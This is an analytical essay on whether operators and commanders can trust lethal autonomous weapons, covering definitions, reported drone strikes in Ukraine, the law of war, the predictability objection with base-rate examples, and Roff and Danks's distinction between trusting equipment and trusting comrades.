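# Trust in lethal autonomous weapons: predictability, calibration and operator training

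## What autonomous weapons are, and who has to trust them

Once a person activates it, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without anyone approving each attack. Warships have carried guns that work this way against incoming missiles for decades. Russia and Ukraine are now trying out small, cheap drones that pick their own targets on the ground. Whoever sends out such a weapon cannot check its choices one at a time, and so has to trust it in some sense. Critics say that no such weapon can behave predictably enough in combat to deserve that trust. The researchers Heather Roff and David Danks have set out a possible reply, which is that operators might learn a weapon's capabilities, values and dispositions by training with it, much as soldiers learn to trust one another by training together. The plausibility of either position depends largely on which weapon is involved and who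 has to trust it.

### What makes a weapon autonomous

Autonomous weapons are usually defined by what they do. According to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the law of war, a weapon is autonomous if, after a person has switched it on, readings from its sensors trigger the use of force. The weapon matches those readings against a "target profile", which is a general description of a kind of object, such as the shape, heat signature, or speed and direction of a type of military vehicle. The person who activated the weapon may know the profile well but does not know which object will match it, or exactly when and where. The Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, has almost the same wording, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own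 target, and killed three in Ukraine*.

An autonomous weapon doesn't need artificial intelligence. A landmine fits the definition because the weight of a person or vehicle sets it off, without anyone choosing the specific target. The ICRC counts mines as autonomous weapons, though unsophisticated ones.

A remotely piloted drone falls outside the definition, because a person watching its camera picks the target and decides to attack, even if software helps to steer. So does software that only recommends targets. +972 Magazine and the Guardian reported that two Israeli systems, Lavender and The Gospel, generate and rank targets for a person to approve; the Israeli military disputes this and describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. The Pentagon's Maven Smart System, which combines drone footage, satellite images and intercepted signals to identify targets, supported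 American strikes in the 2026 war with Iran, according to Fair Observer's *The Future of AI-Enabled Drone Warfare After the US–Iran Conflict*. A hurried officer may approve whatever such software recommends, so in practice the difference from an autonomous weapon can be small. But the strike still requires his approval, whereas an autonomous weapon attacks without waiting for approval, though a supervisor may be able to stop it.

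Some writers on defence treat autonomy as a matter of degree rather than a yes-or-no property. Krause (2021), in *Trusted autonomous systems in defence*, a review of British policy, follows NATO in using the term "systems with autonomous capabilities", on the ground that autonomy varies with the control people keep, the decisions they hand over and the maturity of the machine. That seems right for a whole machine, which may fly itself but wait for permission to fire. For questions of trust, it is more useful to ask only about the attack, and whether a person chose the particular target. The phrases human "in", "on" or "out of" the loop are rough shorthand for the same question, though Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) rightly cautions that they have no agreed legal meaning.

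### Three examples

A close-in weapon system is a gun that defends a ship or a base against missiles, such as the US Navy's Phalanx. Its radar detects an approaching object, its computer compares the object's speed and course with a threat profile, and the gun fires if they match. Crews leave this to a machine because an engagement may last only seconds. They switch the gun to automatic when they expect an attack, monitor it, and can cancel or suspend its fire. Its targets are military by nature, and few civilian objects fly at a warship at the speed of a missile.

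A loitering munition stays in the air over an area until it finds a target, then destroys itself in hitting it. Some models, such as Israel's Harpy, seek out radars. Their target profile is an electromagnetic signal. When the sensor detects emissions from an air-defence radar, the munition dives at the source. People choose the area and the kinds of signal, but nobody picks the individual radar. The wait between launch and strike makes the munition harder to trust than the ship's gun. In that time the enemy may have moved the radar beside a block of flats, which the sensor can't detect because it measures only radar emissions.

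The most common case in Ukraine resembles an autonomous weapon but is not one under the ICRC's definition, because a person chooses the target in advance. An operator flying a small drone finds and marks a target, and software steers the drone through the last seconds of the attack, holding its lock on the target even after jamming has cut the radio link. Soldiers call this "last-mile" autonomy. In tests that Ukraine's defence ministry ran in September 2026, each drone had to lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it while the pilot kept his hands off the controls. A Ukrainian firm, The Fourth Law, sells a module that does this from $150 and claims that it raises hit rates two to five times. The operator still has to trust the software to stay with the vehicle he marked and not switch to the one beside it, because he cannot call the drone back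 once the link is lost.

### What is known about use in war

The ICRC reports that armed forces typically use the autonomous weapons now in service against missiles, radars and warships, mostly in places where there are no civilians or where barriers keep civilians out. Many of these weapons are fixed in place, and in almost every case a person supervises them in real time and can step in. The ICRC also sees these limits loosening, in both where armed forces use the weapons and what they target.

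The clearest evidence of that comes from Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya, a light fixed-wing drone, flew towards a petrol station there in a group of about six, hit a wall and exploded, killing three civilians. Kramer (2026), in the New York Times investigation *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reported that Ukrainian officers and forensic experts believed no pilot had guided it. Molniya drones from attacks on the city had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and the group gave off no radio signals. Investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin modules in the wreckage. These minicomputers cost a few hundred dollars. The Russians had not encrypted the software, so Ukrainian specialists could read the terrain images the drone navigated by and the code showing what kinds of object it was to attack, including propane tanks. Kateryna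 Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, called the strike the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

This is better evidence than outsiders usually get, but almost all of it comes from one side in the war. The reporters saw the remains of two drones, and Nvidia confirmed what the modules in their photographs were, but Meduza's *NYT* (2026) observed that the article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. The software's role may also have been smaller than the headlines suggest. On Kramer's account, people chose the petrol station, and the drone chose what to hit when it got there. The drone never reached its target. It killed the three people by flying into a wall, a navigation failure that would have been just as deadly if the software's choice of target had been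 perfect.

The evidence for an earlier Ukrainian case is much weaker. In June 2026 the drone maker Oleksandr Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist that a Ukrainian unit had tested ten self-targeting quadcopters near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar two years before. HuffPost Greece's *Εξολοθρευτές στο μέτωπο*, which relayed the interview, reports that the drones flew three to five kilometres towards the front in about ten minutes, then entered what he called "Terminator mode", in which they searched for targets and attacked them with no link to anyone. Piloted drones sent afterwards reportedly found a couple of dead soldiers and a truck. Nobody has a recording of the attacks, and Kokhanovskyy did not oversee the test. Kyiv has not confirmed the account, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*,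 from the Ukrainian news site Glavcom, reports that Ukraine's official position is that a person must take part in identifying and confirming the target. The same article cites a 2021 United Nations report suggesting that a Turkish Kargu-2 drone might have attacked autonomously in Libya, again without confirmed deaths.

Both sides have done further testing. Russia's V2U, a loitering munition with the same Nvidia module, has been in combat since February 2025 and went through months of trials in which it selected its own targets, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently Ukraine's defence minister, said his country had tried a fully autonomous system against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea.

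Outsiders usually cannot establish how much a person had to do with a given strike. A last-mile drone and a self-targeting one can have the same airframe, camera and computer, and differ only in their software and in what the operator did before the attack. A drone that flies without a data link may leave no video or operator's log. A missing antenna is weak evidence that a drone chose its own target, because a drone flying to fixed coordinates does not need one either. The Zaporizhzhia investigators learned more because they could read the module, but they would have had to guess much more if the Russians had encrypted it. This uncertainty affects any claim, favorable or unfavorable, about how well autonomous weapons have performed in this war.

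### Whose trust is at issue

The operator activates the weapon, supervises it or works beside it. Most discussions focus on the operator, who has the best chance of getting to know the weapon. The commander decides that the unit will use it, but may never have seen it work and relies on test reports and what the operators say. Other soldiers in the area, perhaps from another unit with no training on the weapon, need it not to mistake them for the enemy. Krause found in 2021 that the armed forces' trust in such systems was underdeveloped, and that there was little research on why or on what would help.

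Trust here means a person's willingness to be exposed to harm from a system's action because he expects it to act well. Civilians are in a different position because nobody asks them whether they are willing. In Zaporizhzhia, they and their defenders have put up some 240 miles of anti-drone netting and propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition. These people need the weapon to be trustworthy, and training its operator does nothing to make them trust it.

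Trustworthiness means the properties of a system that justify trusting it, whether or not anyone does. Reliance is what people do with the system, such as switching it on or accepting its output, whatever they feel about it.

Suppose the crew of a frigate saw the ship's air-defence gun swing towards a friendly helicopter during an exercise. Engineers found the fault and say they have corrected it, but the crew has not forgotten. Some months later, missiles approach the ship too fast for any sailor to aim the gun by hand, so the captain orders it into automatic mode and the crew obeys. The crew relies on the gun completely but does not trust it, and would switch it off at once if there were anything else to use. Whether the gun is trustworthy is a separate question, which depends on whether the repair worked and on what else might confuse the radar that day. A navy could not find out whether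 the gun deserved trust by counting how often crews switched it on, and would learn little about whether they trusted it.

Trustworthiness also differs from reliability, which is how often a system performs its task correctly under stated conditions. Kokhanovskyy said of his quadcopters that everything they found in the area would die. If that is true, they are very reliable, but they would also kill a farmer who lives there or a friendly patrol that has lost its way.

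People can trust a machine too much or too little. In *Trust or Bust*, a review of 45 studies, Cools and Maathuis (2024) describe users who accept a machine's decisions even when these are unjustified, and others who trust it so little that they constantly monitor or override it. How much a weapon must offer to justify trust depends partly on the kind of trust. People may trust something because they know what it will do or, as with a comrade, because they know why he acts.

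### The three legal duties

Commanders also have to consider the law. No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons as a class, and a conference in Geneva in November 2026 extended talks on them by two years without agreeing to negotiate binding rules, the Turkish broadcaster Anews reported. But the existing law of war applies to these weapons as to any other, and it places three main duties on attackers. They must distinguish combatants and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and attack only the former. They must not attack if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive compared with the military advantage they expect, a rule lawyers call proportionality. And they must take feasible precautions to spare civilians, such as checking what a target is, choosing another time or weapon, or calling off an attack if the facts turn out to be different.

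In the ICRC's view, a commander cannot pass these duties to the weapon and remains accountable for the result. With a rifle or a piloted drone, he or his soldiers can judge the target in front of them, but with an autonomous weapon they have to judge earlier, because nobody will know the target until the weapon strikes it. The ICRC concludes that the commander must be satisfied in advance about every strike the weapon might make, wherever and whenever it is active, allowing for changes he could reasonably foresee. It thinks this is possible only under strict limits on the weapon and on where it operates. The list of possible strikes is short for a gun on a warship in open sea, but it is hard to see how a commander would draw one up for a drone searching a town for anything that resembles a propane tank.

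## The objection that autonomous weapons cannot be predictable in combat

To be satisfied in advance about the strikes a weapon might make, a commander has to be able to predict the weapon. Critics say that in combat he cannot. Their objection has three premises and two conclusions:

1. People are justified in using a weapon only if they can foresee what it will do.
2. An autonomous weapon acts according to the circumstances it meets.
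3. Combat produces circumstances that nobody foresaw.
4. So (from 2 and 3) nobody can foresee what an autonomous weapon will do in combat.
5. So (from 1 and 4) nobody is justified in using an autonomous weapon in combat.

Operators need to be able to predict what a weapon will do in order to control it once it is out of reach. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a report for a Washington think tank, argues that control over an unsupervised system requires the operator to be able to predict how it will behave where he is using it, including the conditions in which it will fail, and to correct it when it goes wrong. If he cannot call a drone back, he has only his prediction to rely on. Article 36, a British group that campaigns for limits on weapons, similarly argues that users who do not understand a system well enough cannot predict it, and so lose meaningful control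 over it. *Mystery Machines*, a notice from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), says it is unclear what level of predictability existing law requires and how anyone would measure it.

An autonomous weapon acts according to circumstances, almost by definition. In *Can an autonomous weapons system be trusted?*, an interview with the software magazine Increment, David Danks gives the example of a robot ordered to clear a room of hostile forces. The person who sends it in does not know how it will move through the room or what it will treat as hostile. If he did, he would hardly need a robot that could work those things out. War is also full of surprises, as most people who have been in one would agree.

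The argument's weak point is the word "foresee", which must have the same meaning in every line for the argument to be valid. People can foresee several different things about a weapon.

### Three things people call predictability

In *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a UNIDIR study of military AI, Holland Michel (2020) separates technical from operational predictability. A system is technically predictable if it performs in use as well as it did in testing. It is operationally predictable to the extent that people can anticipate its individual actions. A commander also cares about who and what those actions harm.

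Suppose that a Harpy, the radar-seeking munition, hits 95 of every 100 radars it detects, both on the test range and in war. Its performance is consistent, but the crew that launches it still cannot say which radar it will hit, or when. Even if they could, they would not know the effects without knowing who was near the antenna. With a landmine, everyone knows that it will explode when enough weight presses on it, but not whether a soldier or a child will set it off.

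Plenty of software is deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same output for the same input, yet still surprises its users, because they do not know what input it will get or have never seen how it responds to that input. The predictability that matters for trust is how well a given person can foresee what the system will do in the conditions in which it is used. An engineer who built the target recognition software, for example, may foresee a mistake that would surprise the corporal who launches the drone. *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021), a summary of the institute's research, likewise says that predictability depends on the surroundings and on how well the user understands the system, so it cannot be measured once for all users.

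The argument shows that nobody can foresee an autonomous weapon's individual actions. But the demand for foresight is most plausible when it concerns effects, because those are what matter in law and to most people's consciences. A commander who knew that everything in a stretch of sea was an enemy warship would not need to know which one his weapon would hit. The critic still has to show that the effects are unforeseeable too, which requires evidence about how these weapons surprise their users.

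### Where the surprises come from

Software that has learned to recognise targets from examples works well on things that resemble those examples but may fail on others. Regan and Davidovic (2023), in *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons*, call such systems brittle, and add that operators find it hard to tell when a system is outside the circumstances it can handle. Software that does not learn can also fail in untested circumstances. Scharre recounts that when eight American F-22 fighters first deployed to the Pacific, all their onboard computers shut down as they crossed the international date line. The designers obviously knew about the date line, but their tests had not revealed what the software would do there.

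The most useful recent evidence is civilian, because armed forces do not publish their failures. *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* (Cummings, 2026) draws on the crash reports that American regulators require from operators of self-driving cars. Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot who now directs a robotics centre, sorted the 2023 California crashes by cause. Half were possible false detections, in which the car braked hard for an obstacle that apparently was not there and was hit from behind. Another 33% happened because the car mishandled unexpected behaviour by another road user. Missed detections made up 10% and bad planning 7%. According to Cummings, the designers had anticipated only these last two causes, which would leave 83% of the crashes with causes they had not anticipated.

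In the worst case from that year, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and knocked her into the path of a self-driving Cruise car. The Cruise detected her and braked but still struck her, and she ended up underneath it, where it had no sensors. Its software kept no record that she had been in front of it a moment earlier, so it pulled over to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet.

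Cummings infers the false detections largely from cases where the cars were hit from behind. This happens in about 30% of crashes between human drivers too, so some of the blame may lie with people who followed too closely. Shares of crashes also do not measure how often the cars crash. For the predictability objection, though, crash frequency matters less than the fact that the companies failed to foresee the main ways the cars would fail, even though they were well funded and had worked for years on a task with published rules, on mapped streets.

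An error that testers have found is much less dangerous than one they have missed. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* gives two examples. If tests show that a camera sometimes mistakes trees for civilians, soldiers can watch for that. But if an infrared sensor mistakes the heat of several radiators close together for a group of people, and no test included such radiators, soldiers have no reason to doubt the sensor until after the shooting. UNIDIR (2021), announcing a later study by Holland Michel, described failures of this kind as "both inevitable and impossible to anticipate". "Impossible" is too strong for the cars, because their makers learned from each crash and could then watch for similar ones. It is closer to the truth in a war, where the front, the season and the enemy's equipment may all have changed by the time anyone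 understands the last mistake.

The enemy also deliberately changes the conditions in which a weapon operates. Danks points out that a few pieces of tape can make some cars' cameras read a stop sign as a speed limit, without anyone touching the car. Scharre distinguishes hacking into a system from feeding it false data and from exploiting its regular behaviour to trick it. He also cites an experiment in which image-recognition networks identified patterns of static and wavy lines as animals and other objects with more than 99.6% confidence. An enemy who found such a pattern could paint it on a roof. *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems* (Conn, Assaad and Tessier, 2025) notes that targeting software that recognises people may lead them to alter their appearance or behaviour, or to use decoys. The people of Zaporizhzhia did something similar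 when they propped plastic sheeting around their propane tanks.

Deliberate deception weakens the case for predictability more than chance conditions such as a shadow on the road, because an opposing army will look for ways to fool the weapon's camera and repeat whatever works. Good performance against the enemy last month may therefore be poor evidence of how the weapon will perform this month. Operators want the weapon to behave regularly, but this also makes it easier for the enemy to predict and trick.

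Other surprises come from parts that each work roughly as designed. A weapon's components are linked, so an error in one can set off others like dominoes, as Conn and colleagues put it, and the cause can be hard to trace afterwards. Scharre's main military example is the American Patriot air-defence system during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. On 2 April a Patriot battery reported an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because of interference, possibly from other radars nearby. Its operator brought the launchers to "ready". He had forgotten, or did not know, that the battery was in automatic mode, in which "ready" authorised it to fire. The missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. When Scharre wrote, thirteen years later, Army investigators still could not explain why the missile had homed in on that aircraft.

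Nobody can test every combination in a large system in advance. Scharre reports that the most rigorous testing has reduced software errors to between 0.1 and 0.5 per thousand lines of code. The F-35 fighter has over 20 million lines, so even at that standard it would have between 2,000 and 10,000 errors, most of them presumably harmless. When opposing autonomous systems meet, neither side can have tested its own system against the other's software. Regan and Davidovic worry about a cycle of attack and counterattack too fast for people to stop.

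These problems grow with the time a weapon operates after launch. SIPRI (2020), a Stockholm institute that studies arms and conflict, describes autonomy as putting distance in time, space and understanding between a decision to use force and its consequences. Scharre compares two anti-radar weapons. The HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes, and its crew has to fire it at a known or likely radar. The Harpy can stay up for more than two and a half hours and search a wide area. If both had the same sensor with the same flaw, the Harpy would have over thirty times as long to come across the wrong object, and its crew may not be able to recall it. The HARM's crew can consider whether the particular radar is in a town, while the Harpy's crew can consider only what radars in the area are generally like.

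### One classifier on two roads

Even a weapon that never behaves oddly can have unpredictable effects. Suppose a drone watches a road and attacks every vehicle its software classes as military. The software correctly classifies 98% of military vehicles and 98% of civilian ones. Of the 1,000 vehicles that pass, 50 are military.

The drone attacks 49 of the 50 military vehicles and 2% of the 950 civilian ones, which is 19. About 28% of the 68 vehicles it attacks are therefore civilian. On another road, only 10 of the 1,000 vehicles are military. There the drone would attack an average of 9.8 military vehicles and 19.8 civilian ones, so about 67% of the vehicles it attacks would be civilian.

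| Military vehicles per 1,000 | Military vehicles attacked | Civilian vehicles attacked | Civilian share of those attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 490 | 10 | 2% |
| 50 | 49 | 19 | 28% |
| 20 | 19.6 | 19.6 | 50% |
| 10 | 9.8 | 19.8 | 67% |

The weapon is the same in every row. If *m* is the military share of the traffic and the software identifies both kinds of vehicle correctly 98% of the time, the civilian share of the vehicles attacked is 0.02(1 − *m*) / [0.02(1 − *m*) + 0.98*m*]. When *m* is small, the 2% error rate applies to a very large number of civilian vehicles, while the 98% success rate applies to only a handful of military ones. Statisticians call *m* the base rate, and people are known to be bad at taking it into account.

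The number of civilian vehicles attacked is almost the same on the road with 50 military vehicles as on the road with 10, but the number of military vehicles attacked falls from 49 to about 10. Under the rule of proportionality, an attack that a commander could perhaps defend on the first road may therefore be indefensible on the second. To reduce the civilian share of vehicles attacked to 5% on the second road, while still attacking 98% of the military vehicles, the software would have to misjudge only about one civilian vehicle in 1,900, compared with one in 50 now.

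The Patriot's record in 2003 is somewhat similar. Scharre reports that two of its eleven engagements in the invasion brought down friendly aircraft, an 18% rate that Army investigators called unacceptable. But 60 Patriot batteries were in the field and coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, so the batteries may have had millions of chances to mistake a friend for a missile. The error rate per chance was tiny, but friendly aircraft so outnumbered enemy missiles that it was enough to produce the 18% rate. Eleven engagements are too few to estimate any rate precisely, and a person had approved one of the two shots, but the proportions show why it is not very reassuring to hear that a system is almost always right.

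The example partly supports the critic, because it shows that knowing the weapon is not enough to know its effects. But someone who also knows the traffic can work out the effects, as in the table. The commander is unable to do this only if he doesn't know what is on the road, or if the traffic changes after the drone has left.

### Keeping the weapon where surprises are rare

One answer to this objection is to use autonomous weapons only where combat produces few unforeseen circumstances. Navies have long done this with their close-in guns. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, observes that the Goalkeeper and Phalanx guns have raised far fewer legal and ethical concerns than newer systems, partly because they stay in one position, which limits the surroundings they operate in. Scharre thinks armed forces could lawfully use autonomous weapons in some limited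 situations, such as undersea against military targets with no civilians present.

Each kind of limit reduces a different uncertainty. A limit on place narrows down who is likely to be there. A time limit keeps the commander from relying on outdated information, such as a traffic count taken before a town began to evacuate. A limit on target type lets him choose something that few civilian objects resemble, which is easier with missiles in flight than with lorries. In the road example, he might release the drone for twenty minutes, after a reconnaissance flight had found a military convoy and almost nothing else.

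I think this is the best reply for weapons like the ship's gun, and it refutes the argument as a claim about all autonomous weapons.

However, anyone who gives this reply accepts that the weapon is predictable only in a given place, for a given time and against a given kind of target, so trusting it in one sector of the front does not justify trusting it in the next.

Someone also has to make sure that the limits hold. A clock and a satellite position can keep a drone to its twenty minutes and ten square kilometres, but they can't show that the traffic has changed from a convoy to refugees. Danks doubts that the weapon would detect the change either, because he says engineers are good at building systems that work in a particular context but not necessarily ones that recognise when the context has changed. In Zaporizhzhia, people apparently limited the place by choosing the petrol station,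 but the code also listed propane tanks among its targets. Limiting the place gives no protection if people choose the wrong place or the wrong type of target.

Spazian and colleagues judged in 2021 that constrained autonomy could be feasible and lawful for certain tasks under certain conditions, but that systems which carry out every step of a mission alone were very probably neither. The self-targeting drones since tried in Ukraine make the doubt about feasibility look dated, but they do not resolve the doubt about legality. Their use also shows that armies most want such drones where jamming has cut the radio link and the situation is changing quickly. Commanders will find it hardest to maintain their limits under those conditions.

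### Foreseeing rates instead of acts

A gunner cannot say exactly where the next shell will land, but knows from firing tables how widely shells scatter at that range. People generally don't think this uncertainty makes artillery unjustifiable. Perhaps a commander likewise needs to know only how widely an autonomous weapon's results vary. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* defines predictability along these lines, as the extent to which people can anticipate measurable outcomes such as performance and safety.

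*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) defines predictability in terms of outcomes that arise from the system, its task and its users together. A drone with a known error rate on a known road would count as predictable under this definition, even though nobody could say which vehicle it would attack next.

Scharre also argues against the critics, writing that complex autonomous systems may behave predictably and safely in most conditions, and that it is a common misunderstanding to see them as simply unpredictable. People lack confidence about which conditions will make a system fail.

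The reply does not assume that anyone can foresee the weapon's individual acts, and it means that some civilian deaths are expected rather than accidental. A commander who sends the drone to the road with 50 military vehicles knows that it will attack about 19 civilian vehicles. He has to defend that number beforehand and show that he could not feasibly have reduced it. The Red Cross takes the stricter view that he must be satisfied about every strike the weapon might make, so a good average would not be enough.

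The forecast also depends on how closely the road matches the conditions of use, meaning the terrain, weather, targets, civilians, enemy measures and duration for which the weapon's makers designed and tested it. Firing tables work because shells obey the same physics in every war. The 98% in the example came only from a sample of vehicles, and mud, snow or a tarpaulin might lower it to 90%. On the road with 50 military vehicles, that would raise the civilian share from 28% to about 68%.

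Rare disasters are harder to forecast than everyday errors. Scharre draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that in complex systems where one failure quickly causes another, accidents are unlikely on any given day but inevitable in the long run. Designers often cannot predict the rate of these accidents, because they come from combinations of failures that nobody anticipated. Regan and Davidovic suggest that testers of AI-enabled weapons may have to move away from precise figures for risk, accept some chance of failure, and aim for weapons that fail without doing harm. That is sensible advice, but commanders would still have no reliable rate for the most serious accidents.

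Spazian and colleagues point out that it may be impossible to hold anyone responsible for a failure that nobody could specifically have anticipated. Yet everyone knows that all autonomous systems eventually fail, which might be grounds for saying that the user should have expected some kind of harm.

### Soldiers are unpredictable too

Commanders have always sent out people whose actions they could not predict. A frightened nineteen-year-old at a checkpoint may fire at a family car. Soldiers shoot their own side by mistake, and some murder prisoners. If commanders had to predict what each soldier would do, they could never justify sending an infantry patrol into a village. Critics of autonomous weapons rarely accept that conclusion, so they need either a weaker requirement for predictability or a reason to hold machines to a higher standard.

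One plausible reason is that people make different mistakes from one another. Scharre argues that thousands of soldiers are extremely unlikely to make exactly the same error in the same way, whereas copies of the same software may well do so. If a hundred drones each attack the wrong target on 2% of days, and their errors are independent, the commander can expect about two bad strikes a day and will almost never see ten. If the errors all come from a shared flaw that low winter sun triggers on one day in fifty, the average is still two a day, but nothing goes wrong for forty-nine days and then all hundred drones attack the wrong targets on the fiftieth. A false report or a criminal order can also mislead a whole battalion of soldiers at once, though some of them may still hesitate or refuse.

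People can also notice that a situation makes no sense. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought it absurd that anyone would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and reported a malfunction. He was right, as the satellites had picked up sunlight reflecting off clouds. Scharre uses the case to show the value of a person who can depart from his instructions. The case is famous partly because it turned out well, and nobody knows what another officer would have done. But in the other Patriot accident of 2003, which killed the crew of a British Tornado, the operator accepted the machine's mistaken identification and approved the shot.

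Human errors are at least familiar. An officer can imagine why a tired sentry would mistake a shovel for a rifle, and can post two sentries or shorten the watch. The officer would have no such insight into why software classified a pattern of wavy lines as an animal. This makes a new weapon harder to predict than a new recruit, though the difference may shrink as operators gain experience with particular systems.

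The comparison with soldiers therefore shows that perfect foresight is too much to demand, but not that the weapon is acceptable. Anyone who relies on the comparison has to grant that the weapon will do things nobody expected, and then show that it does less harm than soldiers would on the same mission in the same place. It may well do less harm in some tasks, because a machine does not panic or seek revenge. But outsiders have little evidence to judge by. Cummings notes that armed forces are not open about how AI performs on the battlefield, and she warns against relying on self-driving cars as a precedent, because the companies keep remote human operators to help them. She proposes far more physical testing rather than a ban.

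After months of training with a soldier, a sergeant has a fair idea of how he would respond to a crowd, a child with a toy gun or an enemy who wants to surrender, even if she has never seen him in those situations. She can predict this because she knows what he cares about and how he behaves under pressure. Roff and Danks accept much of the predictability objection, and ask whether operators could come to know a weapon in the same way.

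## Trusting a weapon as equipment or as a comrade

A paratrooper trusts her parachute and the man who jumps after her on different grounds. Parachutes of that type nearly always open, and she needs to know little else about hers. She trusts the man because she has some idea what he will do if they land in the wrong field and the plan no longer applies, and his choice will depend on what he cares about. In *Trust but Verify* (Journal of Military Ethics, 2018), Roff and Danks use this difference to argue that, given how armed forces bought equipment and trained people at the time, soldiers had no good way to trust an autonomous weapon on either ground.

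### Knowing what and knowing why

Predictability-based trust depends only on knowing what the trustee will do, while interpersonal trust depends on knowing why it acts. For a person, that means knowing their values, beliefs and dispositions, or stable tendencies to act in a certain way in a certain kind of situation. Roff and Danks call these two kinds of trust "thin" and "thick" in *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, the slides for a talk on the same argument. Thin trust works only in familiar situations, but thick trust can extend to new ones because a person's reasons for acting usually stay the same.

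Suppose an army medic has treated casualties in order of need in fifty exercises. Anyone who has watched him can predict that he will do so in the fifty-first. If they also know that he does it because he thinks every life counts equally, they can predict that he would treat a badly wounded prisoner before a lightly wounded friend, even if no exercise included prisoners.

Roff and Danks hold that soldiers need only predictability-based trust in equipment. A rifle fires for purely mechanical reasons, which the soldier can leave to the armourer to understand. Soldiers need interpersonal trust in one another because battle changes quickly and training cannot cover every situation.

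The claim about equipment is roughly right, though soldiers also use mechanical explanations. A soldier who knows that sand in the bolt makes a rifle jam can expect trouble in a dust storm, even if he has only fired in wet weather. Soldiers need little such knowledge because a rifle can behave unexpectedly in only a few ways and does not choose whom to shoot.

Soldiers' trust in a comrade depends partly on how predictable he is, as well as on what they know of his values. Armies work hard to make soldiers predictable, with drills, rules of engagement and punishments. A replacement who arrives the night before an attack gets a good deal of trust from people who know nothing about his values, because he wears the uniform and has passed the same course. Discipline also makes values harder to judge, since a soldier who treats prisoners well in front of officers may be decent or may only fear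 a court martial. But drills cover only the situations that someone anticipated, and in other situations a soldier's comrades can rely on little except what they know of him.

### Why an autonomous weapon fits neither

Roff and Danks consider weapons more capable than most of those now in service. These weapons also recognise changes in their situation, respond to them, and make plans that go beyond their immediate goal. Roff and Danks thought such weapons would probably arrive in the near future. They also distinguish autonomy in planning from autonomy in learning. A ground robot that finds its own way round a destroyed bridge can plan, and if its software also changes with experience, it can learn.

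Roff and Danks describe autonomous weapons as "not mere tools, but not moral agents". Soldiers cannot trust such a weapon as they trust a rifle, because it may behave in new ways even in a familiar place. If a unit sends a robot through the same training house twice, it may take a different route the second time because someone has left a door open, and the unit wants it to adapt in this way. Soldiers cannot trust it as they trust a comrade either, because it has no human beliefs or desires and they are unlikely to know what it has in their place. The terms people use to explain each other's reasons may not apply to it at all, especially if it learns.

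This argument does not apply to a ship's close-in gun or the radar-seeking Harpy, which do not plan in this sense. Crews can trust them as equipment within strict limits on place, time and target. The argument also does not seem to apply to the Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia, which has stored terrain images and a list of objects.

Soldiers may still be able to trust even more adaptable weapons as equipment. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* argues that unpredictability affects how, when and where armed forces may use such weapons but does not support a blanket conclusion about them. Mayer (2023), in *Trusting machine intelligence*, a study from Norway's defence research establishment, treats automation and autonomy as two ends of a scale and says that people gradually come to regard an autonomous function as mere automation once they are comfortable with how it performs. He still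 finds the distinction between tool and moral agent somewhat useful, because an autonomous system relies more on something like judgement, and people who trust that judgement need to understand the system's preferences.

Danks himself told Increment that it is a mistake to think of an entire weapon as autonomous, and that people should distinguish its various autonomous capabilities. If so, soldiers can trust some of those capabilities and not others. A crew might trust a drone to stay in the air, as they would any autopilot, but not to tell a fuel lorry from a milk tanker. Roff and Danks's argument would then be narrower, but it would still cover the behaviour that kills people, namely the choice of target and the plans that lead up to it.

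Roff and Danks also claim that soldiers know too little about an autonomous weapon to trust it as a comrade. That depends on what armed forces do, which has begun to change. *What does “trust” mean in relation to AI systems?*, a page of a training tool for British defence staff, summarises Roff and Danks and then discusses a British rulebook of November 2024, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*. The rulebook requires that people who work with AI be suitably qualified and able to understand how their systems work, and that systems be assessed throughout their lives. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* reports that researchers have also developed a survey to measure trust in AI weapon systems and gathered data from more than 80 soldiers.

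These are signs that armed forces take the problem seriously. A rule that operators must understand a system's behaviour and limitations partly meets Roff and Danks's request. However, an operator could satisfy it by learning the conditions in which the system fails, without learning why. Roff and Danks proposed specialist handlers, training with the whole unit, and a new way of developing and buying weapons.

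### The paradox of autonomy

People usually give more freedom to those they trust more. A sergeant who has to post one soldier alone picks the one she trusts most. But Roff and Danks argue that with weapons, more autonomy brings less trust. They call this paradoxical and limit the claim to weapons of the near future.

As a weapon becomes more autonomous, its crew needs to trust it more, because they supervise it less and may be unable to call it back. They also have less to base that trust on, because they have seen a smaller share of what the weapon might do.

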